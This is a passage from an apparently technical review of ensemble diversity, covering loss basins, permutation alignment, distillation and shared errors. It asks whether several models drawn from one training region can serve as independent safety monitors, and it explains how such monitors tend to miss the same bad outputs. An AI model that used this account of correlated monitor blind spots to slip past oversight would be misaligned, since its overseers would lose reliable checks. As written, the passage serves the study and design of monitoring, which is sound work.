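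The problem is easiest to see with scores. Suppose member j gives an answer the score q + s + uⱼ, where q is the answer's true quality, s is an error that all members share and uⱼ is an error of that member's own. Assume that the errors average zero and are independent of one another, and that each uⱼ has the same variance. The shared part s is the common-mode error. Afrin and Shihab derive two results for J members:

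variance of the average error = Var(s) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u)

Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. Averaging shrinks only the individual part of the error, and disagreement reflects only that part. Suppose the errors of five members have a shared variance of 0.4 and an individual variance of 0.6, so ρ is 0.4. The average error then has a variance of 0.52, and the expected disagreement is 0.48. Without the shared error, the variance of the average would fall to 0.12, but the expected disagreement would still be 0.48.

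Afrin and Shihab conclude that no statistic computed from the members' scores alone can reveal the error they share. Take any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero. If the true quality were q + h instead of q, and the shared error were s − h instead of s, the two changes would cancel and every member would give every answer the same score. Any statistic computed from the scores would also stay the same, even though the shared error had changed. For example, three reward models might score one answer 8, 9 and 10 and another 4, 5 and 6. The scores would be the same whether the first answer is four points better or the two are equally good and all three models share a bias towards something in the first.

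Gorbett and colleagues prove the same for yes-or-no verdicts, but they also show that a little outside knowledge can reveal part of the shared error. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger", so that exactly one of the two is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share a mistake, which can be counted without knowing which claim is true. Suppose two models jointly accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true one. The false agreement rate is therefore at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the test can't distinguish these mistakes from agreement on the truth. Models trained to give consistent answers to such pairs rarely accept both claims, so a low count is poor evidence of independence.

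Measuring the full shared error requires comparing the members with something outside the ensemble, usually human labels, a stronger model or a definitive test. This outside standard has errors too. If 1% of the labels are wrong, two perfect checks will both appear to fail on that 1%, and their measured error correlation will be 1. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the standard always appears as shared error. To remove it, they measure the members' errors separately against two standards and take the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The noise cancels if the standards' errors are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors. A definitive test and a human rater might meet that condition, but two closely related language models probably would not.

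Even with perfect labels, joint misses are rare enough that measuring them takes a large sample. Among 1,000 labelled bad outputs, two checks that each miss 5% would jointly miss two or three if their misses were independent and about 21 if they were correlated at ρ = 0.4, a difference that is easy to detect. Among 100, the expected counts are 0.25 and about 2, so a developer who saw no joint misses could not rule out ρ = 0.4.

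## Do models from one region make the same mistakes?

Most of the direct evidence on ensembles from one low-loss region concerns image classifiers, because image benchmarks have thousands of labelled test images, enough to count the mistakes that two classifiers share. These classifiers choose among ten or a hundred classes, while a monitor either passes or blocks an output, which affects how some of the figures apply to monitors.

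### Predictions around one training run

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether networks taken from around a single training run differ in their predictions as much as separately trained networks do. They trained two small convolutional networks and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the networks reached 64%, 71% and 90% test accuracy, respectively. They repeated some of the tests with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

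The experiments used four methods to generate new networks around each trained one. The first takes a step in a random direction in parameter space. The second is dropout, which randomly sets part of the network to zero. The other two sample from Gaussian distributions based on the final part of training, and they resemble the two random terms in SWAG. The diagonal version perturbs each parameter separately, while the low-rank version shifts all parameters together.

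The simplest measure of difference is the share of test images on which two networks give different labels. A less accurate network scores higher simply because its extra wrong answers differ from the other network's right ones. Fort and colleagues therefore divide this share by the sampled network's error rate, 1 − a, where a is its accuracy, and plot the result against accuracy to avoid mistaking lower accuracy for useful difference.

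They also work out two limits for the plot. Suppose the original network has accuracy a₀, there are C classes, and the two networks' mistakes are unrelated. The networks disagree when exactly one of them is right, or when both are wrong and choose different classes:

disagreement = a₀(1 − a) + (1 − a₀)a + (1 − a₀)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

This is the upper limit. For the lower limit, suppose the second network copies the first and then changes a random share of its answers. Its accuracy falls as that share grows, and solving for the share gives

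disagreement = (C − 1)(a₀ − a)/(Ca₀ − 1)

With ten classes, an original network that is 90% accurate and a sample that is 85% accurate would disagree on 23.3% of images at the upper limit and 5.6% at the lower. Dividing these rates by the sample's 15% error rate gives scores of 1.56 and 0.37.

Samples around one training run became less accurate as they differed more from the original network. At comparable accuracy, separately trained networks differed from the original more than any of the four kinds of sample did. This gap was wider on harder datasets and with more powerful networks, so scale may not make nearby models more independent. Even the separately trained networks differed by less than the upper limit, so their mistakes were related too.

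On a map that places networks with similar predictions close together, the samples from each run stayed near that run and apart from the others. Some were far from the original network in parameter space but still made much the same predictions. Distance in parameter space is therefore a poor guide to independence, as it was to loss barriers in some of the earlier experiments.

Raw disagreement can also make the samples look more useful than they are. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, Fort and colleagues fitted a model in which a sample changes a correct answer with probability p and a wrong answer with probability p^0.22. If 5% of the correct answers change, 52% of the wrong ones do. They assumed that a changed answer is equally likely to be any other class, so with 100 classes nearly all the changed wrong answers are still wrong. These changes increase the disagreement even though neither network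 has the right answer.

A further experiment separated two sources of randomness, the starting values and the order of the training examples. Both made predictions differ, but the starting values mattered more. Members of a finetune ensemble differ mainly in the order of examples, the weaker of the two sources.

### Unfamiliar and corrupted images

The members of an ensemble may agree on familiar images because most of them are right. Fort and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. None of the ten classes is right for these images, so the members of a useful ensemble would disagree, which could warn a user that the input is unfamiliar.

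They took five networks from each method and measured how far each network's predicted probabilities p_m were from the group's average p̄. They used a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the sum over networks of KL(p_m ‖ p̄), where KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. The sum is zero when all the networks predict the same probabilities.

| Where the five networks come from | Divergence on SVHN | Relative to separate runs |
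|---|---|---|
| Separate runs from different random starts | 0.384 | 100% |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 | 40% |
| Checkpoints within one run | 0.153 | 40% |
| Low-rank Gaussian cloud (rank 5) | 0.087 | 23% |
| Diagonal Gaussian cloud | 0.034 | 9% |

Five networks from the diagonal Gaussian cloud gave almost the same probabilities for images of house numbers, which none of them could classify correctly. Their agreement would give a developer little more reassurance than one network's answer. These figures don't count shared errors, because any label the networks give a house number is wrong. They measure disagreement, which could serve as a warning, and networks from separate runs disagreed more than twice as much as any set from one run. SWAG combines both kinds of cloud, so neither Gaussian figure applies to it exactly.

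Fort and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths. Separate runs again diverged more than samples from one run did, and this difference was larger on corrupted images than on clean ones. Averaging over separate runs improved both accuracy and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Drawing extra samples around each run improved both further. Corrupted ImageNet photographs gave the same result, although the researchers left the low-rank cloud out of that test because it required too much computation.

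Sampling around a trained network can improve an ensemble's predictions even though the samples closely resemble each other. Fort and colleagues say that separate training runs help more because their predictions vary more. When members are overconfident in the same way, their average is still overconfident.

Some methods that save even more compute produce members that hardly differ. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one set of weights, and each member only rescales the inputs and outputs of every layer with its own short list of numbers. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares four such members with a deep ensemble, using a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members disagreed on almost no images, whether familiar, shifted or from a different dataset, while the deep ensemble's members disagreed substantially on the same images. The network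 is tiny and the task is easy, but both ensembles used the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference.

### Members from successive training cycles

Cyclical methods should do better than sampling around a finished network, because their members can lie in different basins, as the barriers between snapshots suggested. Fort and colleagues tested cyclical stochastic gradient MCMC, which raises and lowers the learning rate as snapshot ensembles do. It also adds random noise to the updates, so that the saved networks approximate a random sample of plausible parameter settings. They ran it with a ResNet-18 from three random starts, with three 50-epoch cycles per run, and compared networks from different cycles of one run with networks from separate runs.

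Networks from different cycles of the same run differed a good deal, but networks from separate runs differed more, and the gap was statistically significant on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fort and colleagues suggest that networks from different cycles are more alike because they share a starting point.

More variety doesn't guarantee a better ensemble when the training budget is fixed. Huang and colleagues tested a version of their snapshot ensemble that restarts from new random weights each cycle, so each member is a separate network with only a fraction of the usual training. With a 100-layer network on CIFAR-100, this version had an error of 18.38%, compared with 17.41% for ordinary snapshots. Its members depended less on each other but were also less fully trained. The difference was narrower in a small network, 22.51% against 21.93%, and Huang and colleagues note that the fresh-start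 version eventually does better when the budget is large.

### Counting shared wrong answers

Two monitors that make the same mistake give a developer no reason to look again, whereas a developer who sees them disagree can investigate, even if both are wrong. Safety therefore depends more directly on how often models agree on a wrong answer than on how often they disagree overall.

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistake. Its measure, average wrong agreement, compares every pair of models on every test image and gives the share of comparisons in which both models assign the same wrong label. If both label a picture of a dog "cat", that is a wrong agreement. If one labels it "cat" and the other "horse", that is a wrong disagreement, which the paper reports separately.

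To build ensembles within one basin, they split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and trained a copy of the same starting network on each. They chose training conditions that left no substantial barrier between the two copies, and took further members from the straight line between them. For comparison, they trained networks from different random starts on one half of the data and confirmed that barriers separated these networks. They did this for a 22-layer ResNet, an 11-layer VGG and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network that ignores the spatial layout of the image.

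| Network and ensemble | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Both wrong, total | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, one basin | 19.7% | 4.5% | 24.2% | 71.2% |
| ResNet, different starts | 10.5% | 8.1% | 18.6% | 77.5% |
| VGG, one basin | 19.6% | 4.3% | 23.9% | 71.6% |
| VGG, different starts | 11.2% | 7.6% | 18.8% | 77.4% |
| MLP, one basin | 24.5% | 16.5% | 41.0% | 50.4% |
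| MLP, different starts | 18.5% | 20.6% | 39.1% | 52.1% |

ResNets from one basin agreed on a wrong answer almost twice as often as ResNets from different starts, and the ratio was nearly as high for VGG. The total number of images that both members got wrong, which is the sum of the first two columns, rose much less, by about 30% for ResNet and 27% for VGG. Much of the advantage of different starts therefore came from members giving different wrong answers to the same image, and only part of it came from both members being wrong on fewer images.

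A monitor that only passes or blocks an output can be wrong in just one way on each output, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. The total is probably the better guide for such a pair, and it suggests a real but moderate penalty for sharing a basin. The near-doubling is more relevant when checks return detailed answers, such as the kind of fault found, and a developer compares those answers.

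The totals depend on how we read the definition of wrong disagreement. Hepburn and colleagues' printed formula gives half a point when only one model is wrong, but their worked example counts only cases where both are wrong. The results fit the example better. Under the printed formula, the two rates would add up to the average error of individual members, which would make a single ResNet from a random start about 81% accurate but a vote of several such networks only 77.5% accurate.

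The two kinds of ensemble also differ in ways other than basin membership. Most of the one-basin members are blends of two trained networks, so they may be closer together than networks trained separately within the basin would be. Blends can also be less accurate than the networks they combine. But in the settings where ResNet-22 and VGG-11 had little or no barrier, accuracy on the line between the two networks fell by only about one percentage point, too little to explain a near-doubling of wrong agreement. The networks at the two ends of each line had trained on different images, while the networks from different starts had trained on the same ones, which should have favoured the one-basin ensembles. The figures for different starts are averages over only two ensembles, so small differences in the table mean little.

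The MLP results suggest that sharing a basin doesn't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. Two MLPs from the same basin were both wrong only about 5% more often than two from different starts. Even within the basin, the MLPs' parameter vectors were nearly orthogonal. Hepburn and colleagues suggest this low similarity as one reason for the small gap and overfitting as another.

### How many separately trained networks is a method worth?

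Wrong agreement compares pairs of models, but a developer choosing between ensemble methods may want one figure for a whole ensemble. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, propose the deep ensemble equivalent, which is the number of separately trained networks whose averaged predictions would be as good as the ensemble's. If 50 samples from a method predict as well as three separately trained networks, the method scores 3.

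"As good" here refers to the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the ensemble gives to the correct class. It rewards confidence in right answers and heavily penalises confidence in wrong ones. The trouble is that a simple adjustment after training can change the score a great deal. A classifier first produces a raw score z for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities:

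probability of class c = exp(z_c / T) / (sum of exp(z_k / T) over all classes k)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Raising it makes a single network less confident without changing which class it ranks first. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the network is 98.2% confident at T = 1 and 88.1% confident at T = 2. If such answers are right 88.1% of the time, the higher temperature raises the average log-likelihood from −0.49 to −0.37, although the network itself has not changed. Temperature scaling means choosing the T that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out labelled examples.

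Without temperature scaling, a method can rank low only because its default confidence is miscalibrated. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues gave each member of a deep ensemble a differently cropped or flipped version of the image. Accuracy improved, but the log-likelihood before temperature scaling (T = 1) got worse. After scaling, the log-likelihood was better than without the altered images. On CIFAR-10, scaling also removed most of the apparent advantage that several more elaborate methods had over a single ordinary network.

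Ashukha and colleagues therefore compare all methods at their best temperatures. They split the test set in half, choose T on one half, score the ensemble on the other and then swap the halves, repeating this for five random splits. If CLL stands for the resulting calibrated log-likelihood, the deep ensemble equivalent of a method with k members is

DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL of l separately trained networks ≥ CLL of the method's k members

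Linear interpolation between the values for whole numbers of networks allows fractional scores. The baseline took a lot of computing, with 128 separately trained networks for each of four architectures on both CIFAR datasets, and 50 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 100 members | CIFAR-100, 100 members | ImageNet, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 17.2 to 100 | 6.2 to 26.8 | 4.2 |
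| Fast geometric ensembling | 2.9 to 5.8 | 4.7 to 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 2.0 to 4.6 | 3.6 to 6.0 | not tested |

Across the four architectures, a hundred SWAG samples were never worth more than six separately trained networks, and fast geometric ensembling did only slightly better. Both methods level off early. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, ten SWAG samples were worth 1.5 separately trained networks, fifty were worth 1.9, and a hundred were worth 2.0. One would expect this if the samples share most of their error.

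On the CIFAR datasets, snapshot ensembles kept improving as snapshots were added, but each snapshot took another 40 epochs of training. Ten snapshots were equivalent to between 1.9 and 5.4 separately trained networks. A hundred took 4,000 epochs, enough to train 13 of the ResNets separately for their usual 300 epochs each. On CIFAR-100, a hundred ResNet snapshots were equivalent to only about six separate networks, so separate training would have been a better use of the same compute. On CIFAR-10, snapshots were the better use of compute, especially with a wide ResNet, where a hundred were equivalent to 100 separate networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separately trained wide ResNets had not trained for long enough.

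On ImageNet, the snapshots levelled off at about four. Ashukha and colleagues blame the learning-rate schedule, which they took from the original work without retuning. They may be right, but then a developer can't count on continued gains from snapshots without testing them on the task at hand. Fast geometric ensembling did worse. Using 50 members reduced the error only from 23.71% to 23.28%, compared with 20.63% for 50 separately trained networks.

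In a more recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rank the methods in much the same way. They conclude that methods that explore several basins consistently give the best estimates of how far to trust a network's predictions. They put SWAG outside that group and treat deep ensembles as the gold standard.

### What the deep ensemble equivalent leaves out

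The deep ensemble equivalent measures average performance on test images of the same kind as the training images, and Ashukha and colleagues deliberately exclude unfamiliar data. In their experiments, the calibrated log-likelihood behind the score had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy, so the score mostly reflects how much an ensemble improves ordinary predictions. It doesn't count the inputs on which every member fails, so a score of 5 doesn't mean five independent checks.

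Separately trained networks are also an imperfect unit of measurement, because they share errors. A single ResNet-110 misclassified 4.66% of the CIFAR-10 test images, an average of five networks 3.77%, and an average of a hundred 3.53%. Averaging a hundred networks therefore left about three-quarters of the error. On ImageNet, averaging 50 networks left 87% of a single network's error. Some of this error may come from wrong or ambiguous labels, and the average can be wrong even when some networks are right. But training more networks on the same data would not remove the remaining error.

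A single network can match an ensemble on calibrated log-likelihood. Ashukha and colleagues averaged one ImageNet network's predictions over 50 differently cropped and flipped versions of each image. The score was −0.805, the same as for ten separately trained networks that each saw one standard crop. The extra views correct mistakes that depend on how the photograph is framed, but anything the network has learned wrongly is the same in all 50 predictions. Averaging a monitor's judgments over 50 paraphrases of a suspicious message might improve them in the same way without adding an independent check.

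### Ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model

The networks discussed so far were all trained from scratch, but developers usually fine-tune their monitors from a pretrained model. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) compared finetune ensembles of five ResNet-50 image classifiers with pretrain ensembles of the same size. It found no significant barriers between members of a finetune ensemble, as Neyshabur and colleagues had earlier.

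The pretrain ensemble was more accurate in every comparison. With ordinary supervised pretraining, it led 86.8% to 85.7% on CIFAR-100 and 64.7% to 62.2% on SUN-397, a dataset of scene photographs. On CIFAR-10, where both ensembles were above 97%, it led by only 0.2 points. The gaps on CIFAR-100 and SUN-397 were somewhat smaller when pretraining used no labels. The accuracy of averaged predictions doesn't measure how often members failed together, but these results fit the other evidence that a shared origin makes an ensemble less varied.

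Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that snapshot ensembles worked best when their members stayed in the shared basin. They fine-tuned a first network and then ran snapshot cycles from it, varying the cycle length and learning rate. Short cycles with a low learning rate produced networks too similar to improve much on a single one. Long cycles with a high learning rate moved later members out of the basin, but those members overfitted the new training data and lost part of the benefit of pretraining. They were less accurate individually, and large ensembles of them got worse with each added member.

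In StarSSE, a variant by Sadrtdinov and colleagues, every later member starts from the first fine-tuned network. The members therefore spread out within the basin from a common centre instead of drifting further away with each cycle. At its best settings, StarSSE closed between 39% and 81% of the gap to the pretrain ensemble on CIFAR-100 and SUN-397.

The improvement on CIFAR-100 disappeared on CIFAR-100-C, whose test images have the same 19 types of corruption as CIFAR-10-C. There, StarSSE ensembles with the settings that worked best on clean images did worse than ordinary finetune ensembles. Snapshots from the gentlest cycles did worst, and their accuracy on corrupted images barely changed when Sadrtdinov and colleagues averaged more of them.

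## Can one region hold models that fail differently?

In most of the experiments on image classifiers, networks from one low-loss region shared more mistakes than separately trained networks did. This may be because every network in such a region behaves alike, or because the region also contains very different networks that the usual sampling methods miss. If the second explanation is right, a low-loss connection between two checks would be poor evidence that they fail together, and a better search might find varied checks within the region.

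### Curved paths join networks of every kind

Garipov and colleagues found that a network less than halfway along a curved path can be as useful an ensemble partner for the starting network as the one at the far end. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues derive from earlier theorems that if a network has enough spare parameters, a continuous low-loss path joins any two good solutions, even ones that rely on completely different features of the input. For example, one classifier might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass behind them. Both would do well on ordinary photographs, but only the second would fail on a cow on a beach.

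A region connected only by curves can therefore hold models that fail very differently. It is much less obvious whether a single basin can.

### Reordering neurons

A simple symmetry of neural networks suggests that it can. Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its own input is negative:

f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁x) + v₂ max(0, w₂x)

In network A, w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and both v's are 1. The first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, so the output is the absolute value of x. Swapping the two neurons gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. The new network also returns the absolute value of x, but it is at a different point in parameter space. Halfway between the two points, both w's are zero, so the output is zero for every input. If the inputs are 1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, the loss is 0 at both ends of the line and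 1 in the middle.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the same operation for a layer of any size. If W is the layer's weight matrix, b the list of constants it adds and P a matrix that reorders its neurons, the reordered network uses

W′ = PW,  b′ = Pb,  W′_next = W_next Pᵀ

The last equation reorders the next layer's incoming weights to match, so the network's output for each input is unchanged. A small network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings.

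High barriers can separate networks that make exactly the same mistakes. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which Rahim Entezari and colleagues made copies of one trained network by reordering its neurons, which leaves its outputs unchanged. The barriers between the copies were about as high as those between separately trained networks. A developer who took a barrier as proof of independence could count one check twice.

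Suppose networks A and B are trained separately, and some reordering of B's hidden units moves it into A's basin. The reordered B gives the same answers as before, so the pair is now a connected ensemble exactly as varied as the original deep ensemble. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that such reorderings exist for most networks that ordinary training finds.

To look for such a reordering, Ainsworth and colleagues go through the layers in random order. For each layer they choose the order of B's neurons that brings B's weights closest to A's while the other layers stay fixed, and they repeat this until nothing changes. The search takes seconds to minutes. It removed the barrier between simple networks that classify handwritten digits, and between ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 if the networks were much wider than usual. At normal width a barrier remained, and on ImageNet they lowered it by at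 most 67%. A failed search doesn't show that no such reordering exists, since nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed good solutions that no reordering can connect, but ordinary training doesn't seem to find such solutions.

Extremely wide networks may not need reordering at all. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, simply averaged the weights of separately trained networks. For ResNet-20s at 32 times the usual width, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 percentage points lower at the midpoint than at the ends. For VGG-11 at 16 times the usual width, the drop was 1.3 points. They explain this by following the signal through the layers. In a wide enough midpoint network, the output of layer ℓ is close to

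(½)^ℓ × (A's output at layer ℓ + B's output at layer ℓ)

In a three-layer network, the final scores are then a quarter of the average of A's and B's scores. The midpoint network ranks the classes in the same order as an ensemble of A and B would, but with much less confidence, which temperature scaling corrects. The effect disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

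Networks this wide are impractical, and Li and Shen's unaligned language models with billions of parameters were far from connected. But the wide networks shared no training, and the straight line between them still had almost no barrier, so we can't tell whether two networks are independent just from whether they are connected.

### Aligning more than two networks

A connected ensemble of five needs a low-loss line between every two members. Sharma and colleagues point out that the published successes with reordering concern pairs. Each pair has a reordering that joins it, but the reordering that joins B to A may differ from the one that joins B to C. A whole set shares a basin only if each network has a single reordering that works with all the others.

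One test of this was to train three networks, A, B and C, separately, align A and B to C, and then measure the loss barrier between A and B. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider, but it stayed much higher than when A was aligned directly to B. So aligning A and B to C could put each of them in C's basin and still leave a barrier between them.

Alignment worked better for families of related networks. A reordering of neurons that aligned A with B also aligned networks forked from A with networks forked from B, as long as the forks came late enough for siblings to share a basin. This fits the earlier suggestion that siblings' neurons still correspond to each other.

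Ainsworth and colleagues proposed a method for larger sets, which reorders each network in turn to match the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average is a poor target because unaligned networks usually average to a bad network outside any basin. It instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on until one network remains. An ensemble has to keep its members, so this method does not produce one.

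In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tried to move all five ResNet-20s in a deep ensemble into one basin. For each ensemble, they drew 50 random blends of all five members and compared each blend's accuracy with the members' weighted average accuracy. The difference would be about zero if the ensemble were jointly connected.

| Dataset | As trained | Each aligned to one reference network | All aligned jointly |
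|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −71.7 points | −25.8 | −14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | −68.2 | −44.9 | −41.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −53.8 | −46.3 | −44.5 |

Joint alignment helped, but the blends were still far worse than the members, especially on the two harder datasets. The permutation argument therefore shows that two networks in one basin can be as varied as a separately trained pair, but nobody has used it to show the same for a set of five networks of practical width.

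### Ensembles confined to one basin

After moving finished networks, Lion and colleagues tried training varied ones inside a basin. They compared deep ensembles with two kinds of connected ensemble, using five members in each and matching the training budgets.

The members of the first kind were forked runs on CIFAR-100. A single network trained for 40 epochs, then five copies continued separately to epoch 190 with different data orders. For the second kind, one network trained for 190 epochs, then continued at a constant learning rate low enough to keep it in the basin. Five checkpoints, saved 190 epochs apart, became the members. Random blends of the members of either kind were about as accurate as the members or better, so both kinds were jointly connected.

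| Dataset | Single network | Deep ensemble | Forked runs | Checkpoints from one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01% | 94.43% | 94.17% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44% | 78.15% | 75.92% | 74.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36% | 62.85% | 59.83% | 58.36% |

On CIFAR-10, the three ensembles performed nearly equally, but a single network was already so accurate that no ensemble could improve on it much. On CIFAR-100, forked runs achieved about half of the deep ensemble's improvement over a single network, and checkpoints from one run achieved about a third. Forking earlier made the members' predictions more varied, but forking too early put them in different basins. Lion and colleagues think this trade-off is a main reason for the gap with the deep ensemble.

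They next asked whether a connected ensemble could match a deep ensemble if it had the deep ensemble to learn from. The technique is distillation, in which a student network trains to imitate a teacher's predicted probabilities. Each student starts from the fork point of the first network in the deep ensemble, so that it ends up in that network's basin, and it imitates a teacher from another basin. Its training loss is

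(1 − β) τ² KL(teacher ‖ student) − β log(probability the student gives the correct class)

The temperature τ, here 3, softens both sets of probabilities in the first term, so the student also learns which wrong answers have relatively high probability under the teacher. With β = 1, the teacher has no influence and the students are ordinary forked runs. Lion and colleagues used β = 0.2.

The distilled ensembles stayed connected and scored 94.46% on CIFAR-10, 77.56% on CIFAR-100 and 62.61% on Tiny ImageNet, close to the deep ensembles' scores. They also did about as well as the deep ensembles on a selection of corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Vision transformers, which are built more like language models, gave weaker results. On CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble of transformers scored 59.9%, the distilled ensemble 58.7% and forked runs 57.8%.

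Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin can contain an ensemble about as accurate as a deep ensemble. This does not show that its members fail on different inputs, and the paper's figures give reason to doubt that they do. The last column below shows the accuracy gained by averaging, divided by the average member's error rate.

| Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Share of members' error that averaging removes |
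|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, deep | 73.44% | 78.15% | 18% |
| CIFAR-100, forked runs | 73.53% | 75.92% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, distilled in one basin | 75.33% | 77.56% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, deep and distilled | 75.20% | 78.42% | 13% |
| Tiny ImageNet, deep | 55.36% | 62.85% | 17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, forked runs | 55.80% | 59.83% | 9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, distilled in one basin | 58.69% | 62.61% | 9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, deep and distilled | 58.65% | 63.29% | 11% |

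Distillation made each member more accurate, but averaging removed no larger a share of the members' error than it did for plain forked runs. The distilled ensemble therefore caught up mainly because its individual members were better. To check whether distillation improves any network, Lion and colleagues also distilled deep ensembles. The members improved about as much as those in one basin, but averaging then helped them less, so ensemble accuracy barely rose. The share of error removed is only a rough guide to how much the members' errors overlap, and counting the images that several members get wrong would be a better measure.

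An obvious objection to the experiment as a whole is that the students got their differences from networks in other basins. Lion and colleagues accept this. They call the method very inefficient, since it requires a full deep ensemble before distillation begins, and they present it as proof that such ensembles exist. They conjecture that a basin contains at least part of what can be found in other basins, but that training can't easily find it without using networks from those basins. A developer who already has the deep ensemble might as well use its members as the checks.

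The result is compatible with Fort and colleagues' finding that samples around a finished network differ little. Forked and distilled members separate much earlier in training than those samples do, so they have more time to diverge.

### Same accuracy, different rules

Accuracy on familiar data can hide large differences in how models reach their answers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

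The runs were nearly interchangeable on held-out pairs from MNLI. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs on average. Each run was wrong on about 16% of pairs, and two runs disagreed on only 6.9%, so both must have been wrong on at least 12.5%. This means that when one run was wrong, a second run was also wrong at least 78% of the time, which corresponds to an error correlation of at least 0.74. All 100 runs were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 pairs, about a third as many as a single run got wrong. Some of those pairs look mislabeled, but many look correctly labeled.

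McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a diagnostic set built to expose shortcuts. A model that predicts "implies" whenever the two sentences share their words will do well on MNLI but will wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". On invalid inferences that swap subject and object, the runs scored between 0% and 66%. On all the invalid inferences that reuse words from the first sentence out of order, they scored between 5% and 55%, averaging 28%.

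So fine-tuning one pretrained model can produce checks that diverge widely on unfamiliar inputs, even when no test on familiar data distinguishes them. That divergence does not make them independent. The worst run missed 95% of those invalid inferences and the best missed 45%, so they must have missed at least 40% in common, which is at least eight in nine of the best run's misses. The runs fell for the shortcut at different rates, but few resisted it most of the time. On passive sentences like the one about the doctor and the actor, no run scored above 4%, so a panel of any size would have failed.

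### Barriers between fine-tuned models

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined whether the positions of the same 100 models in parameter space reflect these differences. For each pair, they measured the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between the two models. The ordinary barrier can miss a rise in loss that follows a dip, because it compares the rise only with the loss at the two ends of the line. They then grouped models with small gaps between them, using only loss on MNLI.

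The models formed two clusters, one of 88 and one of 12. Lines within a cluster mostly stayed at low loss, while lines between clusters crossed barriers. Average accuracy on MNLI was nearly the same, at 84.4% in the large cluster and 83.9% in the small one. On the HANS inferences with reused words, accuracy was 30.1% and 9.6%, respectively. The small cluster seems to ignore word order, while the large one makes some use of grammar, though often through a different shortcut.

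The neuron-matching method from *Git Re-Basin* didn't reorder any neurons in these models, so the barriers probably don't come from differences in neuron order. Longer training didn't bring the clusters together. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, models near the middle of a cluster moved further into it as fine-tuning continued, and only some near the boundary crossed over.

The pattern is weaker on other tasks and models. In the duplicate-question task, the two clusters had similar scores on the diagnostic set, 0.436 and 0.424. In a test of whether sentences are grammatical, one model out of 48 stood apart from the rest and did better on unfamiliar sentences. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, showed barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.

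Juneja and colleagues also looked for curved paths between the clusters and found them easily. Loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant along such a path, but loss on HANS rose to a peak, so some networks on the path did worse on HANS than the networks at either end. An ensemble drawn from the path would have looked fine on familiar data but included members that relied more on the shortcut than either end did.

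### Models trained to use different cues

Lubana and colleagues deliberately trained networks to use different rules, as had happened by chance when BERT was fine-tuned. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images relied on the box, while one trained on plain images ignored it. The researchers could then remove the box, move it at random, or keep it and change the rest of the image. They count two networks as using similar mechanisms if both are unaffected by the same set of changes.

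A curved path joined the two networks easily. Its formula is

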